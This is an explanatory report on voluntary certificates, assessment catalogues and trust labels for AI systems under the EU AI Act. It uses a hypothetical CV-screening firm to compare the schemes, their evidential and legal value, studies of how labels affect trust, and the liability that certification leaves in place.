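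### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It covers management systems for AI, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its AI could affect individuals and society, train its staff, audit itself and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation selects those it needs and justifies leaving out the rest.

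Organisations that only use AI can apply too, as the testing company SGS points out in *EN 18286* (2026). A retailer that screens applicants with Brenmark's tool could therefore obtain a certificate for how it manages the tool, although the AI Act has no conformity assessment for deployers.

Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for management system audits. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including their auditors' competence. It does not cover product certification, so meeting it would not show that a notified body such as Kaltenhof can assess face recognition.

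### Why the certificate does not show that a system complies

Suppose Brenmark also sells software that schedules interviews. An auditor checking whether the company follows its testing procedure might sample only the scheduler's records, find them in order, and never open the file on the CV tool. The certificate would be sound because it concerns the company's procedures, but it would not be evidence of how the CV tool treats applicants over 55.

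Even if the auditor picks the CV tool, the criteria differ from the Act's. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) work for BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification. In their webinar, *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, they find nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 that matches Article 17's requirements for a regulatory compliance strategy, serious incident reporting or communication with authorities. The ISO standard's data controls are optional, and for monitoring after sale it offers only an evaluation of the organisation's own performance.

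The certificate has no special legal standing either. The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for Article 17, so following it gives no presumption of conformity with that article, let alone with Articles 9 to 15.

The certificate can still save Brenmark work. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap with EN 18286 as high for management responsibility, planning, documents, staff and internal audits. A firm that already has these can concentrate on what is missing, mainly the requirements, tests and documentation for each system. The rating is BSI's own, and BSI sells both kinds of help, but it is plausible because most ISO management standards share this structure. The certificate is also evidence that an outsider found the company reasonably well organised. Article 99 of the Act lets authorities consider a firm's technical and organisational measures when they set a fine, so the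 certificate might also help Brenmark if it is fined.

### Certification to EN 18286

A certificate for EN 18286 would match the law more closely, because that standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. In July 2026 SGS was offering certification to ISO/IEC 42001, but only training, gap assessments and pre-assessments for EN 18286. The Commission has since cited EN 18286, which makes a certificate for it more valuable to customers.

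The presumption of conformity comes from following the cited standard, with or without a certificate, although Naderi and colleagues call certification one possible route to it. If a certifier wrongly concludes that Brenmark follows the standard, the certificate doesn't create the presumption. Certification would give Brenmark an outside check on the first of the three steps in internal control, but Brenmark would still have to examine the tool and its documentation on its own.

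Certifiers may also differ in how they audit. ISO/IEC 42006 is written for the international standard. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed two broader documents as unfinished: prEN 18285, the European framework for conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC 42007, which gives guidance on designing AI assessment schemes.

Companies without high-risk systems could also seek certification but would benefit less. EN 18286 defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements, and most of those requirements do not apply to a music recommender. By Naderi and colleagues' count, an auditor could assess about 47% of the clauses for such a company as written and another 37% after reinterpreting them, while the remaining 16% would lose their content. They warn that without clear declarations of what the audit covered, the certified quality "collapses toward an empty statement".

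That is unusually frank for a certifier. But another slide in the same presentation wrongly states that every provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need a third-party conformity assessment. Neither Brenmark nor its customers will need one. A small firm that believed the slide might pay for a service the law does not require.

### How an assessment catalogue argues from risk to evidence

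An assessment catalogue is a structured questionnaire for examining one AI system. The best-known German example comes from Fraunhofer IAIS, a public research institute. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz et al., 2023) is a translation of this catalogue, which first appeared in German in 2021. The catalogue covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Developers can use it to write their documentation, and outside assessors can use it to check that documentation or plan their own tests.

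The assessor first describes the system and decides which parts belong to it. For Brenmark, these would include the model, the software that reads the CVs and the screen that shows the ranking, but not an employer's payroll software. The argument then proceeds as follows, using fairness as an example.

1. **Protection need.** The assessor rates the damage that unfair treatment could do as low, medium or high. The catalogue's examples of a high need include visas, university admissions and automated lending, so a recruitment tool would probably be high as well. A dimension with a low need drops out of the assessment.
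2. **Objectives and criteria.** The assessor identifies the specific risks, such as a model that learned from old decisions to mark down older applicants. The objective states when the remaining risk would be acceptable. The criteria make this checkable, if possible with a metric and a target, for example an average gap of at most two points between equally qualified applicants.
3. **Measures.** Brenmark lists what it did about the risk in the data, the model, the surrounding software and daily operation. It might remove graduation years, retrain the model and compare scores by age every quarter. For each measure it supplies documentation, a test report or a description of the process.
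4. **Residual risk.** The assessor compares the evidence with the criteria and records every shortfall. A gap of three points would miss the target without automatically failing the tool. The assessor then weighs all the shortfalls in fairness against the high protection need.
5. **Overall judgement.** Finally, the assessor considers the dimensions together, because a measure that helps one can harm another. Explaining the scores in more detail, for instance, might help applicants manipulate them.

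Reliability can never have a low protection need. Poretschkin and colleagues observe that if it did not matter whether a system worked, its owner could replace it with one that gives random answers.

This procedure makes each judgement traceable, so a reader who disagrees with the verdict on Brenmark's tool can find out whether the assessor overlooked a risk, chose a lax target or accepted weak evidence. Poretschkin and colleagues deliberately left targets out of the catalogue because a target that suits one application would be too strict or too lenient for another. Their example is translation software. A German standardisation roadmap recommends a score of at least 35 out of 100 for social media posts and 45 for medical letters, on a scale that measures how closely the output matches a human translation. Nobody has agreed on comparable figures for CV tools.

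The last step also gives a provider some leeway, because an assessor may accept gaps that are within reasonable limits and unavoidable because dimensions conflict. Brenmark could argue that closing the age gap would make the ranking less accurate, at least when measured against past hiring decisions. An independent assessor might reject this argument because those decisions are themselves doubtful, but an assessor employed by Brenmark would be more likely to accept it.

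The institute designed the catalogue to supply much of the technical documentation that the Commission's 2021 proposal required. The catalogue does not follow the adopted Act article by article, and completing it has no legal effect, but researchers still use it.

### A self-certification of emotion recognition software

The fullest public account of such an exercise is *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025). It covers the emotion recognition software from the art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression, which took two attempts to assess. The researchers first applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the original open-source program, which visitors had tried in New York in 2018. Because its developers had moved on to other work, the researchers relied on the code repository, articles, videos and answers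 from the former lead developer, and filled the remaining gaps with assumptions.

The assessors rated the protection need as medium for fairness, reliability, data protection, and autonomy and control, and as low for the other two dimensions. They then examined only fairness and reliability. On reliability, they concluded that the software performed well enough but needed better documentation and robustness tests. The software failed on fairness because nobody had defined the groups to compare or measured any bias.

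The first attempt could only end in a pass or a fail because there was no development team to correct the faults. For the second attempt, in 2026, Autischer and colleagues rebuilt the software so that they could change it. They tested the rebuilt version, improved it, and went through the catalogue again for the same two dimensions.

The tests revealed a fault that the researchers had missed a year earlier, when they judged the performance acceptable from the documentation. The rebuilt model recognised the right emotion out of four in about 54% of images, but gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Its entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four answers. The model gave all four emotions nearly equal probability, even when its answer was right.

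This is good evidence that an assessor should test a system as well as read about it. However, the tests were run on a rebuilt copy of the network, which may differ from the original more than the researchers intended. The original has 15,640 parameters according to the 2025 paper, while the copy has about 1,700 according to the 2026 paper.

The researchers then replaced the model with a larger one with more than 300,000 parameters and added a third collection of photographs. They expanded their 23,630 images to 259,930 by adding altered copies that imitated poor light, blur, headscarves and caps. They also labelled the images by gender, race and age, which was necessary to measure fairness.

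| Measurement | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence in the answer | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy by gender, race and age | No labels at first | Measured |
| Verdict on reliability | Not met | Met |
| Verdict on fairness | Not met | Met, with a known weakness for people over 70 |

The improved version passed the reliability test because its accuracy exceeded 60%, a minimum that does not come from the catalogue, and because its confidence had risen. The rise in confidence is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that is 79% confident on average should ideally be right about 79% of the time, and this one was right 68% of the time. If the confidence figure covers all the test images, the model's confidence went from far too low to somewhat too high. A wrong turn in a film does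 no harm, but a doctor or recruiter who saw "79%" next to a result would trust it too much.

The fairness figures also depend on another AI system, FairFace, which estimates a person's race, gender and age from a photograph and supplied at least some of the labels. If FairFace often mistakes 72-year-olds for 65-year-olds, the measured gap between the age groups will be wrong.

Autischer and colleagues do not report hours or costs, but the effort was clearly considerable. They had to rebuild a network, find and label new data, and repeat the tests, even though the system has only four possible outputs. They left out data protection and autonomy for lack of time, although they had rated both as medium, so by the catalogue's own logic the overall judgement is still missing. In 2025, they had found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, with questions that nearly repeated one another and little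 guidance on how to answer them. They also criticised its focus on documents, which makes it almost useless for a project that consists only of code.

They were more positive about using the catalogue during development. Its questions helped them find the missing labels and the low confidence, and they wrote the documentation while improving the software instead of reconstructing it afterwards. This seems the best reason for a firm like Brenmark to use a catalogue, and it applies even if nobody recognises the result.

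Autischer and colleagues do not claim to have shown legal conformity. They point out that completing the catalogue gives no presumption of conformity, because it is not a harmonised standard, and does not replace the procedures in the Act. A provider would also need a quality management system, full technical documentation, a plan for monitoring after sale, and a check that the Act does not prohibit the intended use.

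Like the Lyon firm, the provider would also need a notified body until the Commission cites the missing standards, because emotion recognition counts as a biometric system. Completing the catalogue, however well, would not remove this requirement.

### MISSION KI and the VDE trust label

Two related German schemes turn an assessment into grades. VDE, the electrotechnical association, published the older one, VDE SPEC 90012, in April 2022. The specification, *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022), breaks down five values (transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability) into criteria, indicators and observable facts. For each indicator, an assessor chooses a level from A to G. For documenting the origin of its data, for example, a provider gets an A if it has structured datasheets that record who collected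 the data, by what method and how it was handled, and a G if it has documented nothing.

The specification sets no minimum rating and does not take the product's risk into account, so a tool could legitimately carry a label with an A for privacy and a G for fairness. Hauschke and Hildebrandt leave it to customers, companies or governments to demand a certain level. The scheme covers some subjects that the AI Act leaves to voluntary codes, such as ecological sustainability and working conditions in the supply chain. It was developed by a narrower group than a European standard would be, because VDE's procedure does not require all interested parties to take part. Bosch and the Digital Trust Forum initiated the work, and experts from BASF, Siemens, SAP, TÜV Süd and several universities contributed.

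The newer scheme, MISSION KI, is for systems below the high-risk threshold. VDE developed it with PwC Germany, TÜV AI.Lab, the AI Quality & Testing Hub and Fraunhofer IAIS, according to VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025). The German digital ministry paid for it. The standard draws on VDE SPEC 90012, the Fraunhofer catalogue and a federal catalogue for AI in the cloud, according to *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's collection of tools.

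Brenmark could use MISSION KI as intended for its interview scheduler, but not for its CV tool. Brenmark would describe how the scheduler is used, rate the protection needs and grade the evidence from A to D. A criterion with a high protection need requires an A, whatever the other criteria's grades are. The scheduler passes if every criterion reaches its required grade. Brenmark can do all this itself and decide whether to have an outsider check the result.

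The OECD entry describes a pass as a plausibility check, which indicates that the measures seem appropriate but does not quantify the remaining risk. The result applies to a single version of the system and lapses if the purpose, the system or the conditions of use change materially. This rule is stricter than the AI Act's rule for Brenmark's high-risk tool, whose internal assessment can remain valid indefinitely even if the applicants change.

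The project that developed MISSION KI ended in December 2025, but its software is still available as open source. VDE sells support for assessments, including a workshop and help writing the final report (VDE, *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Since VDE and the customer document the results together, the service is closer to consulting than to an independent audit.

### Private seals

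Firms that want a seal from an outside body can turn to the AI Quality & Testing Hub (AIQ), which evaluates and audits AI systems. VDE's web page *When Does Artificial Intelligence Earn Trust?* lists AIQ beside VDE's own advisory services and still promotes the two grading schemes. The AI Act's limits on advisory work by notified bodies do not cover private seals, so a buyer would have to ask whether the same people both advised the provider and assessed its product.

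TÜV Saarland's *Geprüfte KI-Anwendung* (2025), or "tested AI application", is another private mark. Its published criteria require a provider to monitor the system in operation, keep logs for an appropriate period, and describe suitable processes for development and testing. It helps that the criteria are public, but the assessor has as much freedom to interpret words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" as the provider has under the Act.

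More labels may follow. In November 2024, the IEEE Standards Association announced a joint specification that combines VDE SPEC 90012 with its own CertifAIEd programme and the Positive AI framework. It presented the specification as a step towards a global trust label. The EU-funded test facility for smart cities is developing the *Citcom Label*, a set of digital badges for separate aspects of trustworthiness. A city buying traffic software could check online whether a badge is genuine and which criteria it represents.

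### capAI and Z-Inspection

In 2022, Luciano Floridi and colleagues at Oxford and Bologna published capAI, an assessment procedure to help providers prepare for internal control. A provider reviews its system at each stage from design to retirement and keeps the resulting protocol private. It also fills in a datasheet for the EU database and, optionally, a scorecard for customers. Keeping the protocol private is sensible because a firm will describe its mistakes more openly if its competitors cannot read about them. But capAI follows the Commission's 2021 proposal, so Brenmark would have to check every step against the current Act.

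In Z-Inspection, which Roberto Zicari and colleagues presented in 2021, a team of experts from different fields agrees on the limits of the inspection and declares conflicts of interest, then works through realistic situations in which people use the system. The team matches the problems it finds to the expert group's seven requirements and recommends how to address them. One team examined Danish software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A trial had found that the software recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, but that its alerts did not significantly improve the dispatchers' performance, which testing the model alone would not have shown.

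Neither procedure leads to a legally recognised certificate. Z-Inspection comes closest to involving affected people, which the binding requirements neglect, but it needs a panel of specialists for each system. Two panels might also reach different conclusions, so the method suits a hospital deciding about one important system better than a firm comparing ten products.

### Certificates under data protection and cybersecurity law

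Some voluntary certificates have a basis in EU law. Under Article 42 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an accredited body or a data protection authority can certify that an organisation's processing of personal data meets approved criteria. A certificate lasts at most three years. Europrivacy, which the European Data Protection Board approved in 2022, was the first scheme valid across the EU.

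Brenmark could have its storage and scoring of CVs certified in this way. Under the GDPR, employers may use only data processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a certificate can help to prove them. Authorities can also consider the certificate when setting a fine. The certificate does not reduce anyone's responsibility for complying, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. A certifier would check matters such as the legal basis for using the CVs and how long Brenmark keeps them, but a tool that handles data lawfully can still rank people badly.

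Of the voluntary certificates, only a cybersecurity certificate has a direct effect under the AI Act. The first scheme under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act, EUCC, has been open for applications since February 2025. An accredited laboratory tests a product against a security target, a document in which the maker states which threats the product should withstand.

The presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity part of Article 15 covers only what the certificate covers. This limit matters for AI because EUCC builds on methods that laboratories have long used for chips and smart cards. If Brenmark's security target covered stolen passwords but not hidden instructions in a CV, the certificate would still be valid, but the presumption would not cover the attack that applicants are most likely to try.

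### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What is examined | By whom | Criteria | Effect under the AI Act | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Certifier, under ISO/IEC 42006 | AI management, with selectable controls | None | Certification on offer |
| EN 18286 | Provider's quality management | Private certifier | Procedures for Article 17 | None from the certificate; following the standard gives a presumption | Cited in October; preparatory assessments on offer in July |
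| Fraunhofer catalogue | System and its processes | Provider or outsider | Six dimensions; assessor justifies the targets | None | In use, but older than the Act |
| MISSION KI | System below high risk | Provider; outsider optional | Six dimensions, graded A to D | None | Project over, tool available |
| VDE SPEC 90012 | System and its processes | Provider or outsider | Five values, graded A to G, no minimum | None | Still on offer in its 2022 version |
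| capAI | System and its development | Provider | The 2021 proposal | None | Published, needs updating |
| Z-Inspection | System in its setting | Panel of experts | The expert group's seven requirements | None | Published method |
| GDPR certification | Processing of personal data | Accredited body or authority | Approved data protection criteria | None; some effect under the GDPR | Available |
| EU cybersecurity certification | Product's security | Accredited laboratory and certifier | The product's security target | Presumption for part of Article 15 | EUCC available since 2025 |

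An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would probably be the easiest for Brenmark's sales staff to use, since large customers already know similar certificates for quality and information security. Applicants would benefit more if the firm hired an independent tester to work through the fairness part of the Fraunhofer catalogue, with access to the model and permission to publish the results. The tester could measure the age gap without relying on Brenmark's figures, but could not settle how large a gap is acceptable.

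## What certificates and labels tell buyers and users

An employer comparing two CV-screening tools can see what each one costs, but not how many good candidates it overlooks. A certificate or label could help a firm show that its tool is good, but only if firms with bad tools would find it hard to get. Experiments suggest that labels raise people's trust even in products they know almost nothing else about.

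### Certificates as a market signal

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. His example was used cars. Suppose a good CV tool is worth €30,000 to an employer, a bad one is worth €6,000, and half the tools on sale are good. An employer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, €18,000. If a good tool costs €20,000 to develop and support, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Employers then realise that only bad tools remain, and pay €6,000.

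If employers trust a certificate, a certified tool sells for €30,000 and an uncertified one for €6,000, so the certificate is worth €24,000 per sale. Suppose an assessment costs €4,000, and that good tools always pass but bad ones pass only one time in ten. The maker of a bad tool with one customer can expect to gain €2,400 from applying, which is less than the fee, so it does not apply. If a lax assessor passes half of the bad tools, the expected gain rises to €12,000 and applying is profitable. Sanctions can restore the deterrent, but if there is a 30% chance that someone later exposes a bad certified tool, the penalty would have to exceed about €53,000.

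The fee alone does little to deter the maker of a bad tool. With ten customers instead of one, the maker could expect to gain €24,000 even from the strict assessment, and so would apply. When makers can earn more from a certificate, the assessment has to leave bad tools less chance of passing by luck.

The value of a certificate to buyers also depends on which firms apply. Established firms may rely on their reputation instead, while an unknown firm with a poor product needs a certificate. Suppose half of 1,000 tools are good. If 20% of the good tools and 80% of the bad ones are submitted, and the assessor passes 95% of the good submissions and 30% of the bad, then 95 good tools and 120 bad ones are certified. Only 44% of certified tools are good, compared with about 52% of the rest. An employer would therefore be more likely to get a good tool by choosing an uncertified one, even though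 the assessor passes good tools about three times as often as bad ones.

### Online trust seals

Something similar seems to have happened with website seals. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, two American organisations, charged companies up to about $8,000 a year for a privacy seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared about half a million popular sites with and without the seals. He judged their trustworthiness using data from SiteAdvisor, where he served on the advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

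| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Edelman found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when he controlled for traffic and type of site, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which can fail the tests in more ways. After testers entered an email address on one certified site, the address received 485 emails a week from many different senders.

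Edelman attributes the result to weak checks. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of their own practices. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it required no member to make changes in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local business bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its sites did better, but three bad ones are too few for a firm conclusion, because chance alone would produce a number that low about 7% of the time. The stricter seal also stayed small and later stopped accepting new applicants.

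TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before receiving the seal. This shows that the process had some effect, but not that the sites that passed were better than those that never applied.

A better objection is that SiteAdvisor tested how many emails a site sent and what its downloads contained, neither of which TRUSTe's privacy seal restricted. But visitors who saw the word "trust" probably did not know that. An employer who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could likewise mistake an audit of Brenmark's procedures for a test of its CV tool.

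The AI Act makes the CE mark compulsory for high-risk systems, so the mark does not depend on which companies choose to apply. This also means that buyers cannot use it to distinguish Brenmark from a careless competitor. From December 2027, both companies will need the mark to launch a new CV tool, and each will award it to itself.

### How labels change trust in AI

The largest early study of AI labels used an existing label, the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which covers security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, who matched the Swiss population in age and gender. Each respondent chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as music recommendations. They rated both from 0 to 100, read about the label, then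 rated both again as if the AI had received it.

| Rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

These effects are small to medium. Some of the increase may come from the study's design, since no one rated a second time without the label, and respondents could guess what the researchers hoped to find. In the interviews, only 2 of the 12 people understood "fair user interaction" as the label's creators meant it. Some wanted information on the AI's accuracy, which the label lacked, and warned that leaving it out could lead to blind trust.

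*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 128, 232 and 846 people, which used random assignment to remove the problem of repeated ratings. Most of the experiments concerned MyJob, an imaginary system that decides whether the participant gets a job interview. In the largest, with a broadly representative British sample, people rated the competence of a labelled system at 5.06 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.27 for the same system without a label. The effect was about as large for music recommendations as for jobs.

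Two of their other findings should worry regulators. A label that listed the expert group's seven requirements raised trust more than a plain one, although participants saw no further evidence that the system met them. People also rated an unlabelled system's competence at 3.92 if they had seen a labelled one, and at 4.21 if they had seen no label. Labels could therefore harm a good firm that cannot afford certification. Under the AI Act, they could also mislead buyers about risk, because only high-risk systems carry the Act's CE mark. A buyer who took the mark for a quality label would trust Brenmark's CV tool more than its lower-risk interview scheduler.

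Other experiments found weaker effects, or none. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally left trust unchanged but raised it among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read that a specialised foundation and a panel of experts had awarded the label. A seal from an unfamiliar testing firm may help Brenmark less.

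### Whether trust goes to the systems that deserve it

The studies with imaginary products show how easily a label alone changes people's opinions, but they cannot show whether labels help people trust the right systems, because the products had no actual quality. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people in Germany and Austria pictures of invented smart fridges and voice assistants, with green, yellow or red labels assigned at random. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green. People rated unlabelled products about the same as those with yellow labels.

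That last result is a problem for voluntary labels. If buyers treat a missing label as average, a firm that expects a red label will not apply for one. A graded label would reveal poor products only if every firm had to display it.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, built a market in which AI systems differed in quality. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, 30 cases in all, and earned money for correct answers. For each case, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Some participants saw a label with each system's measured accuracy, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones.

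By Bayes' rule, the value of such a label depends on how many systems in the market are bad. If three of the ten systems are bad, a system with a high-accuracy label has an 87.5% probability of being good. With six bad systems, the probability for the same label is 67%. With nine, it is only 25%, so a buyer who trusts the label will usually be wrong.

With labels, participants mostly avoided the low-accuracy systems and earned enough more to make up for a doubling in the number of bad systems. The labels improved their choice of systems but did not lead them to delegate more often. Another group saw exactly which systems were good, yet delegated only about 58% of cases to them and earned around 20% less than they could have. Better information evidently does not guarantee the wider use of AI that the Commission hoped for.

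OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises an experiment in which 644 people used AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted a certified system about a tenth more than an uncertified one and were less vigilant. Afterwards, their trust depended mainly on how well the system had worked, and they were more disappointed by a poor system if it was certified. But certification also led people to follow correct advice from unreliable systems more often.

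Experience can therefore correct the impression a misleading certificate gives, if users see the results. Participants in the lemons experiment learned after every case whether the answer was right. But a recruiter almost never learns that an applicant ranked 140th would have been excellent, so the trust a certificate initially creates may last in recruitment.

### What professional buyers can ask for

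Employers do not have to rely on a mark. They have Brenmark's instructions for use and can ask which version an assessor tested, against which limits, and who set those limits. An employer could also submit 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in age and compare the scores. This would directly measure how age affects the tool's scores, which a certificate for the company's management does not.

In March 2025, a Commission-supported network of public buyers published updated model contractual clauses for public bodies buying AI. The full version is for high-risk systems, and a lighter version covers other AI. The full version makes the main requirements of the AI Act contractual obligations to the buyer. The supplier must demonstrate compliance on request, cooperate with audits and help the buyer explain individual results to the people concerned. The clauses are voluntary and leave matters such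 as payment, intellectual property and liability to the rest of the contract.

These clauses would give a city that buys Brenmark's tool a contractual right to evidence behind the instructions for use, which the Act does not provide. Private employers can use the same clauses. A large retailer could probably make a firm of forty people accept an audit, but a restaurant with one vacancy would have to take the standard terms.

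Even a well-informed buyer may not pay for fairness. Akerlof's argument assumes that whoever buys a bad product also suffers from it. An employer suffers if the tool recommends poor candidates, but when it wrongly rejects good ones, they bear most of the harm. The employer might reasonably prefer a cheaper tool with a four-point age gap to a more expensive one without it, unless a court or an authority makes the gap costly. Better certificates would not solve this, because the employer already has the information.

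### What the CE mark tells consumers

A CE mark means only that the manufacturer declares that the product meets the EU laws requiring the mark. It does not mean that the product is better than others or that it comes from Europe. Few shoppers are likely to know that a number after the mark identifies a notified body.

The CE mark is even easier to misread on products that use AI. A wireless speaker with a voice assistant carries the mark because laws on radio equipment and other matters require it. The assistant is usually not a high-risk system, so nobody has to assess it against the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy or human oversight. The mark looks the same as the one on a medical device whose AI a notified body has examined. A consumer has to read the declaration of conformity to find out which laws the mark refers to.

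The consumer organisation ANEC (2026) concludes that the mark is for authorities "rather than for consumers". It wants manufacturers to show the mark in digital compliance information instead of on products or packaging. It also calls for compulsory accreditation of notified bodies, which would strengthen the assessments behind the mark. The standards organisations CEN and CENELEC value the mark more. In *European Product Act*, their response to the review of EU product law, they ask that digital product passports (electronic records of a product's compliance and other data) preserve the clarity and legal certainty the mark provides.

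ANEC's proposal seems right for software, which has no packaging. For toys, removing the mark from the box would prevent some misunderstandings, but shoppers would find it harder to notice when a product lacks it.

Consumers may also hear that a company follows EN 18286. They cannot conclude from this that a particular product is fair, because the standard lets each company set its own limits. CEN-CENELEC announced that the standard means "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI" for consumers, which is a reasonable hope because better procedures should catch more faults.

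The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices gives consumers some protection against false seals. It bans companies from displaying a quality mark without authorisation and from falsely claiming that a public or private body has approved a product. It does not require genuine seals to have strict criteria.

### What people subject to a decision can find out

A job applicant usually sees neither the certificate nor the CE mark, which Brenmark may show only on the recruiters' login page, so she depends on rights to information. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about people must tell them it is using one. The article does not expressly require the employer to name the product.

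She needs the name to find Brenmark's entry in the EU database. The public entry describes the system, lists the countries where it is available, and shows whether the provider has withdrawn or recalled it. It also includes the instructions for use, so she can read the same accuracy figures as the employer, but she will not find the test data or her own score there.

A job applicant cannot look up which AI tools a private employer, such as a supermarket, uses. She can find out more about a city council, because public authorities must register their use of Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, and include a summary of their fundamental rights impact assessment.

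Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. To answer well, the employer would tell the applicant that the tool ranked her 140th because of a gap in employment, and that the recruiter read only the top 50 CVs. She would not learn from this whether the tool ranks older people lower in general.

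Data protection law may give a job applicant more information. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. The same may apply to an applicant's score if a recruiter rejects nearly everyone who scores low. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a telephone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company invokes trade secrets, an authority or a court must weigh them against her right to an explanation.

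To prove discrimination, though, an applicant needs to know how others fared. In *Meister* (2012), a company had twice rejected a 45-year-old software developer, who wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to this information, but that a national court could count the employer's complete refusal to disclose anything as one sign of discrimination. A rejected applicant today is in a similar position, but she can also complain under Article 85 to the market surveillance authority, which must take complaints into account but need not investigate each one. She depends on an authority or equality body to obtain the provider's files for group comparisons.

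### What the CE mark means for liability

A provider can still face claims for damages over a product that carries the CE mark. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

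Suppose the mammography software misses an obvious tumour and the patient's treatment starts a year late. A court would ask whether the software was as safe as people are entitled to expect and as the law requires. The manufacturer could cite its certificate as evidence, but the certificate would not decide the case. The law excuses a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but a manufacturer could hardly use this defence for a voluntary standard.

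The AI Act's requirements may help the patient more than the mark helps the manufacturer. If she shows that the software broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes that it was defective. Once she has presented a plausible claim, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. That evidence could include the technical documentation, which customers have no right to read.

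The job applicant gains little from these rules. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. She can still sue the employer under national discrimination law, or claim compensation under the GDPR if someone processed her data unlawfully. Brenmark's own declaration that its tool conforms would do little to help the employer justify the ranking. If the employer lost, it could try to recover the money from Brenmark, which is a good reason to settle liability in the contract.

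Certifiers face less pressure. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, and Edelman proposed making such organisations pay for negligent mistakes. In the EU, national law mostly determines whether a certifier must compensate people harmed by its mistakes, as the dispute over TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants showed. An employer who pays extra for a certified tool should therefore check whether the certifier accepts any liability towards customers, or only towards the provider that hired it.
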